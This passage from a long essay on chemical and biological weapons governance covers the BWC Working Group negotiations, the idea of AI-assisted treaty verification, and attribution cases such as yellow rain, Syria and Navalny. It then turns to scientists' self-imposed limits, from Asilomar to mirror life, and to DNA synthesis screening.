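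Iran and Russia have caused the most delay. Iran wants all seven topics treated equally, and it used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the review conferences in 2016 and 2022. Guthrie regards Iran's objections as mainly substantive. Russia has long called for a binding protocol, but it has often objected on procedural grounds. In December 2024 it blocked a plan to adopt the two mechanisms early at a special conference, and its objections over the role of observers have kept the annual meetings from discussing substantive issues. It also wants states to declare their military laboratories abroad, a proposal aimed largely at the United States. A week before the August 2026 session, Iranian and Russian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC.

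Both countries could do this because the Working Group decides by consensus. Its chairman, Meyer, the Brazilian who had attended the earlier talks, has tried to soften the rule. At Canada's suggestion, he began rejecting amendments that only one delegation supported, and told delegates that "this is not the Security Council". That helped with individual paragraphs, but a single state can still block the whole report. Defenders of consensus argue that an agreement is of little use if important states reject it. This is a serious argument about verification, since inspectors need the cooperation of the countries they visit, but it is less persuasive about a study group's timetable. Several delegations want the rules of the new bodies to require consensus as well.

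By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks, up from about half in December 2025 and three-quarters in February, according to support unit figures reported in CBW Events. The report is further from completion than the latest figure suggests, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional until the whole text passes. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private. The unresolved parts include economic sanctions, the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meetings.

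The final session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Any agreement would go to the review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates are already asking whether another forum, perhaps one based on the 1925 Geneva Protocol, would be more productive.

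### Using AI to verify the ban

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by building "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, because the United States had resisted binding verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

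The White House published no plan, and the United States held a lunchtime event at the December meetings in Geneva instead of submitting a working paper. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held another event, on using AI to implement the convention. According to UNODA's meeting page, AI offered practical uses in the near term and would offer more once models were more mature and better data were available.

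An AI system for verification would probably combine the yearly forms with scientific papers, satellite images, trade records and genetic data. It would look for discrepancies, such as a laboratory that buys far more equipment than its published work requires, and pass them to human analysts. Inspectors in Iraq found a similar discrepancy by hand when they noticed the country's huge imports of bacterial nutrient.

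Smith and colleagues consider such systems largely conceptual. The data are incomplete and easy to misread, and peaceful and forbidden research often look the same. False alarms would be a serious problem because violations are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 laboratories are doing forbidden work, and a system detects nine of them but also wrongly flags one percent of the others. About 100 of its 109 alarms would be false. Inspectors would then have to visit the flagged laboratories to find the nine violators, and the BWC has no inspectors.

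More capable models would reduce the errors, but they could not reveal what happens inside a closed military laboratory or oblige a government to admit inspectors. States would also have to trust the system. Guthrie asks in CBW Events whether they would accept a finding if nobody could explain how the AI had reached it, and whether a shared system trained on classified information might leak that information. A government accused by American software could claim that the software was biased. Smith and colleagues add that the parties have no agreed procedure for challenging an AI's finding, so using AI could lead to more disputes.

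They are more optimistic about modest administrative uses. A language model could compare a country's new form with last year's, point out inconsistencies and draft the text for an official to check. This would help the understaffed ministries that now file late or not at all. Governments could also keep time-stamped digital records that reveal later tampering, although these cannot show whether the original entries were true.

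Fluegel agrees that AI cannot verify the treaty on its own, but thinks diplomats should treat Trump's speech as a political opportunity. If the United States can present stronger implementation as an export of American technology, it may support measures it would otherwise resist. That was a reasonable hope in December 2025, but since then American diplomats have kept promoting AI tools in Geneva while trying to narrow what verification would cover and questioning whether it should be legally binding.

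## Accusation, investigation and punishment

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, so its parties can only accuse one another and hope that others believe them. Disgracing a violator requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack or broke a rule. When attribution fails, every suspect can deny the act and other governments have an excuse to do nothing.

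Attribution is especially hard with biological weapons because an outbreak may be natural and the suspect often controls the place where it began. Accusers can also be mistaken or dishonest. A false accusation does lasting harm because a government that is later accused correctly can cite it in its defense.

### Who can investigate

The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons if a member state asks. There are no permanent inspectors, so governments nominate experts and laboratories, and the Secretary-General assembles a team from their nominees. The team needs permission to enter the country. Such teams have investigated chemical attacks but never a suspected biological one.

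The BWC gives parties two ways to pursue an accusation. Under Article V, a party can call a formal meeting of all the parties, which has happened only twice. Cuba called the first meeting in 1997, accusing the United States of releasing crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and the meeting reached no firm conclusion. Russia called the second in 2022. Under Article VI, a party can complain to the Security Council.

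The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has full-time investigators under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but their powers depend on the country. In Syria, one team establishes whether an attack took place and another identifies who was responsible. Elsewhere the OPCW has no standing mandate to name culprits. Fernando Arias, then its Director-General, said in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that the member states would have to decide on each further country separately. He also said that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over the alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war.

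| Instrument | What it examines | Who can start it | Can it name a culprit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | Alleged use of chemical or biological weapons | Any UN member state | Sometimes, but the team sent to Syria in 2013 had no mandate to |
| BWC Article V | Any problem under the treaty | Any party | Only if all the parties agree |
| BWC Article VI | A suspected breach | Any party | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes the investigation |
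| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | Alleged chemical attacks in Syria | The OPCW, since 2014 | No |
| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team | Attacks in Syria that the OPCW has found likely or certain | The OPCW, under a 2018 decision of the parties | Yes |
| OPCW technical assistance visit | Samples and other evidence | The state that wants help | No |

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins in Laos and Cambodia. The alleged victims were mainly the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight in Laos, and Khmer Rouge soldiers fighting the Vietnamese in Cambodia. American officials said the poisons were trichothecenes, which moulds produce. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson pointed out that both the BWC and the Geneva Protocol cover such poisons, so Haig was alleging that two treaties had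 been broken.

The officials had three kinds of evidence: refugees' accounts of about 400 attacks, samples of a yellow substance that had supposedly fallen from aircraft, and laboratory reports of trichothecenes. Meselson and Robinson (2008) conclude in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that none of it was sound. Meselson was a leading participant in the dispute and so not a neutral judge, but many of the documents he and Robinson cite come from the American government.

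In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined some of the yellow substance under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries found the same in at least 100 samples. American intelligence analysts answered that the attackers had added pollen to carry the poison into the lungs, and one called it a "very clever, clever mixture". But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia and that no two spots contained the same blend, so the substance was unlikely to have come from a weapons factory.

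Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist, recognised the spots as the droppings of wild honeybees. In March 1984 he and Meselson went to Thailand to find out whether bees could produce enough to resemble rain. They were caught in a five-minute shower of droppings, and Papers Past's *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces* records that one spot hit Meselson on the forehead. The bees flew too high to see easily. Hmong refugees who had described chemical attacks identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison. Chinese villagers had made the same mistake in 1976, which scientists from Nanjing University corrected after examining the spots.

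The interviews were unreliable too. In 1979 an army team let its interpreters select only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, then asked them leading questions. From late 1983 a team from the State and Defense Departments questioned people again and compared their accounts. A man who had claimed to have seen six deaths "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about them. Another described gas attacks when he was in a group but denied them in private. A resistance leader had lived for eight years where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, and he said he had never seen any sign of one.

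Almost all the positive results came from a University of Minnesota laboratory that had previously handled large amounts of trichothecenes and could easily have contaminated its samples. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found none of the toxins. A later army intelligence report listed 24 positive results among 146 people who had not been attacked.

Defenders of the charge replied that the attacks had largely stopped before the careful interviewing began, and that the toxins had decayed before other laboratories could test for them. Meselson and Robinson answer that the pure toxins are stable in storage but disappear from the body within hours, so positive blood tests from weeks after an attack are hard to believe. Nobody recovered a chemical munition. In 1984 a State Department official quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*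 still dismissed the bee theory as "pure speculation".

The bees explain the yellow spots but do not account for the deaths. Hmong villagers were under bombardment and many were ill, and some Hmong still resent an explanation that seems to make light of what they went through. But the evidence did not support the charge of toxin warfare, which the American government never withdrew. The joint team reported in November 1985 that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions, and outsiders learned this only from declassified telegrams.

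The US government was right about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. But by the mid-1980s, anyone who had followed the argument about the bees had good reason to doubt its claims about Soviet germ weapons, and the Soviet Union benefited from that doubt.

### Iraq's gas attacks

Investigators had much better evidence against Iraq, but few governments wanted to act on it. In March 1984 UN experts confirmed that Iranian soldiers had been exposed to mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons without saying who had used them. Two years later, after another investigation, the Council named Iraqi forces but imposed no penalty.

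Most of the governments that could have punished Iraq preferred it to Iran. The United States restored diplomatic relations with Baghdad eight months after the experts' first report and gave it intelligence on Iranian positions. When Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988, killing several thousand people, the State Department suggested that Iran might share the blame. Later that year Iraq refused to let a UN team investigate other attacks on Kurds. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol, again without naming Iraq.

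Iraq's gas attacks led Western governments to tighten controls on exports of the chemicals that Iraq had bought from their companies, and made the negotiation of the CWC more urgent. But Iraq itself faced almost no punishment for using gas until it invaded Kuwait.

### Syria

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area of Damascus. A UN team confirmed that sarin had been used but had no mandate to name the attacker. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia then helped broker a deal under which President Bashar al-Assad joined the CWC and gave up his chemical weapons, and the Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal.

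Inspectors supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Assad declared 26 sites, but the OPCW believes he left out roughly 100 more, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. His forces soon began dropping chlorine, which Syria could lawfully keep for industry, and in 2017 they used sarin on Khan Shaykhun. Disarmament probably still saved lives, because most of the later attacks used chlorine, which kills far fewer people than sarin.

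A joint UN and OPCW team named the Syrian government as responsible for several attacks, but in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. In June 2018 the CWC's parties, who can decide by vote, gave the OPCW the task of identifying those responsible. In 2020 its new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the village of Lataminah. The OPCW gave Syria about three months to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did not comply. France then proposed, on behalf of 46 countries, to suspend Syria's rights in the organisation, as the Oman Observer reported. Syria and Russia called the OPCW politicised, but the parties approved the suspension in April 2021. It was the first time they had suspended a member's rights, according to Newsday (2026). In 2023 they decided to block sales of dual-use chemical goods to Syria, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Note to Syrian rebels*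 (2024) recounts.

Losing its voting rights in The Hague is unlikely to have troubled a Syrian government that was fighting for its survival. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights* (2026) describes the suspension as largely symbolic, though a political signal. The effect of military force is harder to judge. The United States struck Syria after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, yet a year later Assad's forces used chlorine in Douma. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after a larger strike in April 2018, but by then Assad had recaptured most of the area around Damascus and had less need of gas.

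Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the investigators in. They have obtained tens of thousands of documents and found nerve agent traces and undeclared munitions. In January 2026 the attribution team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had injured 35 people by dropping a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, more than nine years earlier.

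The clean-up has had setbacks. When inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo that month to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, Syrian officials told them that the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Of the 26 gaps that the OPCW had identified in Syria's declarations, 19 remained open in March. The OPCW's Executive Council still restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). Restoring those rights in exchange for access was reasonable, and it shows other governments one way a state can recover its standing.

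Individuals have faced less pressure than the Syrian state. Gregory Koblentz, a chemical weapons specialist at George Mason University, finds that Syria has made the most progress on destroying the weapons and has taken promising steps towards holding officials accountable, while victims have received the least attention (summarised in Pandora Report's *Future-Proofing Biosecurity*, 2026). Meanwhile, the United States has lifted sanctions on some of those involved. *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad's Chemical Weapons Scientists?* (Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep, 2026) traces that decision to June 2025, when the United States was normalising relations with Damascus.

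### Russia's charges about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of paying for biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had in fact supported these laboratories since 2005 to secure dangerous germs left over from Soviet times and improve disease detection. Russia produced documents about the laboratories' germ collections and research projects, and cited an American patent on a drone. None of this showed that anyone held an agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful work could not justify. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme.

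After the Article V meeting ended without agreement that September, Russia made the first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained.

Russia's 2022 accusation was weak, but the treaty offered no way to refute it. Independent laboratories had been able to examine samples in the yellow rain dispute, but in 2022 the parties had only rival statements, and each government tended to believe the side it already trusted. Russia could therefore keep repeating the accusation, which suggests that innocent states also benefit from credible investigators.

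### Present allegations

The most serious current charges concern secret biological programmes. In its annual compliance report, the US State Department (2025) judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the BWC. It is more cautious about China and Iran, saying that their research raises concerns.

The published evidence concerns capability and secrecy more than weapons. Russia is renovating a military virology institute at Sergiyev Posad that belonged to the Soviet programme, and has never told the other parties about its military sites. North Korea can grow and genetically engineer microbes, and has filed only one declaration, in 1990, saying it had nothing to report. The State Department may have better evidence that it cannot publish. But in 2003 the United States said that Iraq had mobile germ factories, which turned out not to exist, so other governments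 have some reason to hesitate before taking such findings on trust.

The evidence from Ukraine is firmer. OPCW experts have visited three times at Ukraine's request, and in several instances samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that the CWC forbids as a method of warfare. The OPCW has not said who used it. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States blames Russia, and Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* cites a Ukrainian military count of nearly 400 uses in February. Russia makes similar charges against Ukraine and asked for an OPCW visit in July 2025. The two sides were still discussing the terms in March 2026.

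A third case is the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Swedish government's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) accuses Russia of breaking both the CWC and the BWC.

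Russia says that Navalny died of natural causes. Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) reports that Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative at the OPCW, dismissed the allegations as "absurd insinuations". Russia also argues that the CWC does not cover epibatidine, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. That argument fails because the CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Arias confirmed that using any toxic chemical to kill is forbidden, whether it came from a frog or a laboratory, and that the BWC may also apply.

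The evidence for the toxin comes from the five accusing governments' own laboratories, and the governments did not explain in their statement how they obtained the samples. By contrast, when Navalny was poisoned with the nerve agent Novichok in 2020, the OPCW itself confirmed the substance. But if the five governments are right about the toxin, the Russian state is the obvious suspect, since it controlled access to him.

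The governments put formal questions to Russia through the OPCW on 5 March 2026. Russia replied on 13 March and France wrote again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The governments could also demand a challenge inspection, but Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, doubts it would help. He says in Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* that the poison probably came from an ordinary laboratory, where staff could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived.

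### What violations mean for the norm

Scholars and campaigners read this record in opposite ways. Richard Price took the denials and outrage over chemical attacks in Syria as signs that the taboo still had force. On this view, a norm is in trouble when violators no longer bother to deny breaking it. Later events further support his view, since no government has claimed a right to use poison gas and Assad's successors treat his arsenal as a disgrace to get rid of.

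Others look at the consequences violators have faced. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, notes that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, even though they are banned and generally thought to have little military use. FDD's *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026) argues that Russia had little reason to stop because it had faced no formal OPCW investigation or penalty over earlier poisonings.

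A government's denial of an attack doesn't establish that a norm restrains it, because governments deny attacks both when they fear disgrace and when lying has no consequences. Going to great lengths to hide a violation is better evidence of a norm. Assad did this by concealing about 100 sites from inspectors. The use of Novichok in Salisbury in 2018 is harder to interpret, because the Soviet Union had developed the poison and its use pointed directly to Russia. If the attackers wanted other exiles to know Russia was responsible, its denial was only a formality.

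The consequences of a violation are easier to measure. Russia needed 66 votes to keep its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023 and got 65. It received 56 the next year and 51 in the election after that, according to TASS. Russia has lost standing, though the invasion of Ukraine probably explains much of the loss.

The clearest sign that the norm against chemical weapons is eroding would be other states copying the violators. Governments with no powerful protector would start using the weapons, and armies would begin to train with them openly. So far, few states are confirmed to have used them in recent years, and Russia's veto protected the worst offender. This is why the allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan matter, but nobody has properly investigated them. The use of tear gas in Ukraine is another warning, because soldiers who use a banned chemical every day may stop regarding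 it as banned.

My reading of this evidence would be too confident if it extended to germs.

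## Limits that scientists set on their own research

Some biologists have limited their own research, usually before anyone had made a weapon and often with accidents more in mind than attacks. They have agreed to moratoriums, which pause a line of research, and written codes of conduct for scientists. Companies that make DNA to order have begun checking what a customer wants and who the customer is before filling an order, which is known as screening. Nobody could enforce these limits at first, but governments have since made some of them conditions of research funding.

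### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common bacterium. A colleague called to object that the virus might cause cancer. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Berg first dismissed the worry, then talked it over with friends and dropped the experiment.

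DNA joined from different organisms in this way is called recombinant DNA. On 26 July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two types of recombinant DNA experiment until they could meet to discuss the hazards. One type involved drug resistance in bacteria and the other animal viruses. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and had more to lose from a pause than most.

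The pause lasted seven months. From 24 to 27 February 1975, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, 21 of them from the news media. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the organisers invited them individually and limited the numbers to encourage frank discussion. On the last day, an overwhelming majority agreed by show of hands that most of the work could go ahead with suitable containment, which meant both secure laboratories and weakened microbes unlikely to survive outside them.

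In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that grew out of the conference, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. They have lasted half a century, but in its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards, not just recombinant DNA.

Asilomar did not deal with weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to discuss this. A working group had asked for an international treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose, but the organisers left this out of their draft statement. In the final session, some participants tried to add that certain experiments were too dangerous to do under any circumstances. Berg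 proposed a compromise that scientists should not do them with any containment "available today", which left open whether better containment could make them acceptable later.

The organisers said they left biological weapons out of the discussions at Asilomar because the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already covered them (South Seattle Emerald, 2025). They were right about the law, and the BWC's parties confirmed in 1980 that the treaty applied to recombinant DNA. But the Soviet Union, which sent respected scientists to Asilomar, had already started using the technique in its secret weapons programme. A debate there would hardly have stopped a government that was about to break a treaty, but it might have made more biologists aware that their work had military uses. Meselson could have told them this, but he was not there, and Cobb found no sign that anyone had considered inviting him.

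Critics have also accused the Asilomar scientists of protecting their own interests. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, "there would be others who would step in", one of the lawyers told Michigan Public (2025). The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* argues that defining the problem as technical helped to justify self-government, since only scientists could solve a technical problem. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists critical of genetic engineering, sent a document but no delegate. One member said that a single left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

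The organisers could reply that few people outside the field understood the hazards in 1975. Agreement was also uncertain, because James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, opposed making any declaration. The criticism is more convincing about the agenda than about the outcome. Researchers who only wanted to be left alone would not have proposed expensive containment, although the scientists no doubt preferred their own rules to a law written by politicians.

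### The influenza pauses

In late 2011 two teams were about to publish experiments that had made H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, spread more easily between mammals. The American government, on the advice of its biosecurity advisory board, asked the journals to leave out key details. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. One leader, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, acknowledged that they had worried that the government might stop the research, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012).

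The pause on H5N1 transmission research lasted a year. By October 2012, three of the scientists who had started it were arguing in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) that some countries now had adequate safety conditions and that the work was essential to prepare for a pandemic. In January 2013, 40 of the scientists who had joined the pause declared it over.

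The scientists had decided for themselves when they had answered the public's concerns. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. He also complained that researchers and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the official meetings. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that *Nature*'s editors agreed in an editorial that this assessment was missing, but credited the pause with better explanations of safety precautions and closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits.

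The pause also did not prevent publication of the results that had caused the alarm. The advisory board reversed its recommendation in March 2012, although six of its 18 members opposed the reversal for Fouchier's paper, and the journals published both papers in full while the experiments were still on hold.

Funders restrained the research more than the scientists' own promise did. When the pause ended, Fouchier planned to restart within weeks, but only the work that NIH did not fund. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other team, had to wait for American agencies to finish writing their funding rules.

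On 17 October 2014 the United States government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, usually called gain-of-function research. The pause lasted until 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review of risky proposals, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains. It was three times as long as the earlier voluntary pause, and researchers could not end it themselves. But it applied only to federal money. CIDRAP News' *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* notes that the new review did not settle how scientists should publish risky findings.

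### The call not to create mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its DNA from one form and its proteins from the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 an international group of 38 researchers wrote in *Science* that nobody should try. They feared that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that scientists were probably at least a decade away from being able to make them.

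Some scientists once thought mirror life would be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis promoted it as a form of biology that would not interact with the rest of life. Church was among the 38 who signed the call in 2024.

These researchers acted earlier than the influenza scientists, who paused only after they had their results. In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference there, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. This is stricter than a pause because it has no end date and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead.

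It may be impossible to meet that burden. At a meeting of experts convened by the British government, participants said that "we won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being", according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Researchers can study separate mirror molecules, but these may reveal little about how a living organism would behave. The evidence of danger is also indirect. An immunologist quoted by AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, thought the original analysis included too little about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work. This uncertainty is a reason to study the risk further, but hardly a reason to make the organism.

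Official bodies responded fairly quickly. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the researchers' recommendations in September 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists discussed the risks at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes similar discussions in Japan. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and accessible to more people.

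Funders were slower to commit. UKRI, the British government's research funder, merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. A biosecurity expert told The Biologist (*Danger in the mirror*) that he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as an intermediate step. The United States went further in July 2026. A footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) counts the creation of mirror organisms as research that federal agencies may not fund.

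Some of the scientists behind the statement say in Think Global Health that they know of nobody who now has the long-term goal of creating mirror life, but that self-restraint is not enough. They argue that if the technology became available, a determined person would be very hard to stop. This is also a good argument for restraint now, because a secret programme would have to develop for itself any methods that scientists had declined to develop openly. The delay would depend on which preliminary work continues, and scientists want to continue some of it because mirror molecules may make useful drugs.

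### American rules on high-risk research

The American government has repeatedly rewritten its rules on dangerous biological research. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy on dual-use research and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, due to take effect in May 2025. According to Reason (2025), the Trump administration suspended it in January 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. The replacement came out at the end of July 2026, almost eleven months late.

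Earlier rules relied on lists of regulated pathogens. The new rule defines forbidden research by its likely outcome, such as making an agent more harmful. Like the BWC's general purpose criterion, this definition covers unlisted organisms but requires judgement. Researchers first assess their own proposals and sign a statement about them. A new independent board reviews the doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no problem. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

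The policy also applies to some privately funded research, because any institution that receives federal money for the life sciences has to report high-risk work that others pay for. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Stopping all such research would require legislation, according to the policy.

Infectious disease experts raised a different objection in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). They warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, much as the influenza researchers had argued in 2012. The policy, which the article says is planned to start in mid-November, partly addresses this concern. It does not prohibit the development of vaccines and treatments, and the board can speed up its review of research needed in an emergency.

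### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order DNA from specialist companies instead of making it themselves, so these companies can check work that no funder sees. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a supplier finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers follow a protocol drawn up by an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

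Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a customer, so a company that skips it can win business from more careful competitors, and a dishonest customer needs to find only one such company. Responsible companies therefore have a commercial reason as well as a moral one to want a law, and many have asked for one. By contrast, the scientists who feared government action in 1975 and 2012 had a self-interested reason to avoid regulation.

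The United States first made screening a condition of research funding through a 2024 framework for federally funded researchers who buy synthetic DNA. Trump's order of May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the newer system is workable for federally funded science, but that Congress would have to cover other buyers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced in January 2026, that would do this by requiring suppliers to screen both orders and customers. In June the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other executives and scientists in calling for compulsory screening. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports their warning that AI could erode the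 knowledge barriers that had kept biological weapons out of reach.

An American screening law would not bind suppliers abroad that sell only to foreign customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that such a law could still spread screening widely, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply. This could be faster than negotiating a treaty, but it would work less well if large suppliers could do without the American market.

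Even supporters of screening do not expect complete coverage soon. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants public information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are lax. Keeping attackers unsure is sensible, but it limits what outsiders can learn about whether companies are keeping their promises.

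### Codes of conduct and AI tools for biology

A code of conduct is meant to influence scientists before they place an order or apply for a grant. The best-known international example is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, a set of ten principles that institutions can adapt for their own codes. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed them. Under the guidelines, scientists should consider possible misuse throughout a project, from design to publication, and institutions should train their staff and provide ways to raise concerns.

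The guidelines carry no penalties, and the BWC's parties did not agree to endorse them at their 2022 review conference. The guidelines' main achievement is that Chinese and American institutions agreed on a common text even though their governments distrust each other. A code may help a scientist who has never thought about misuse, but it would have done little for a Soviet biologist whose employer was secretly violating a treaty.

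More than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins initially signed a similar code in March 2024. Their commitments included assessing the risks of their software and buying DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The second commitment is useful because a protein designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes it. But the signatories did not promise to withhold any particular tool, and nobody checks whether they comply.

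Some developers have also withheld data from their models. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its Evo 2 model on DNA from across the living world, but left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This makes the model harder to misuse, but also less useful for some medical research. The omission is easier to undo than a restriction on a commercial chatbot, whose owner can refuse requests, because others can download Evo 2 and train it further.

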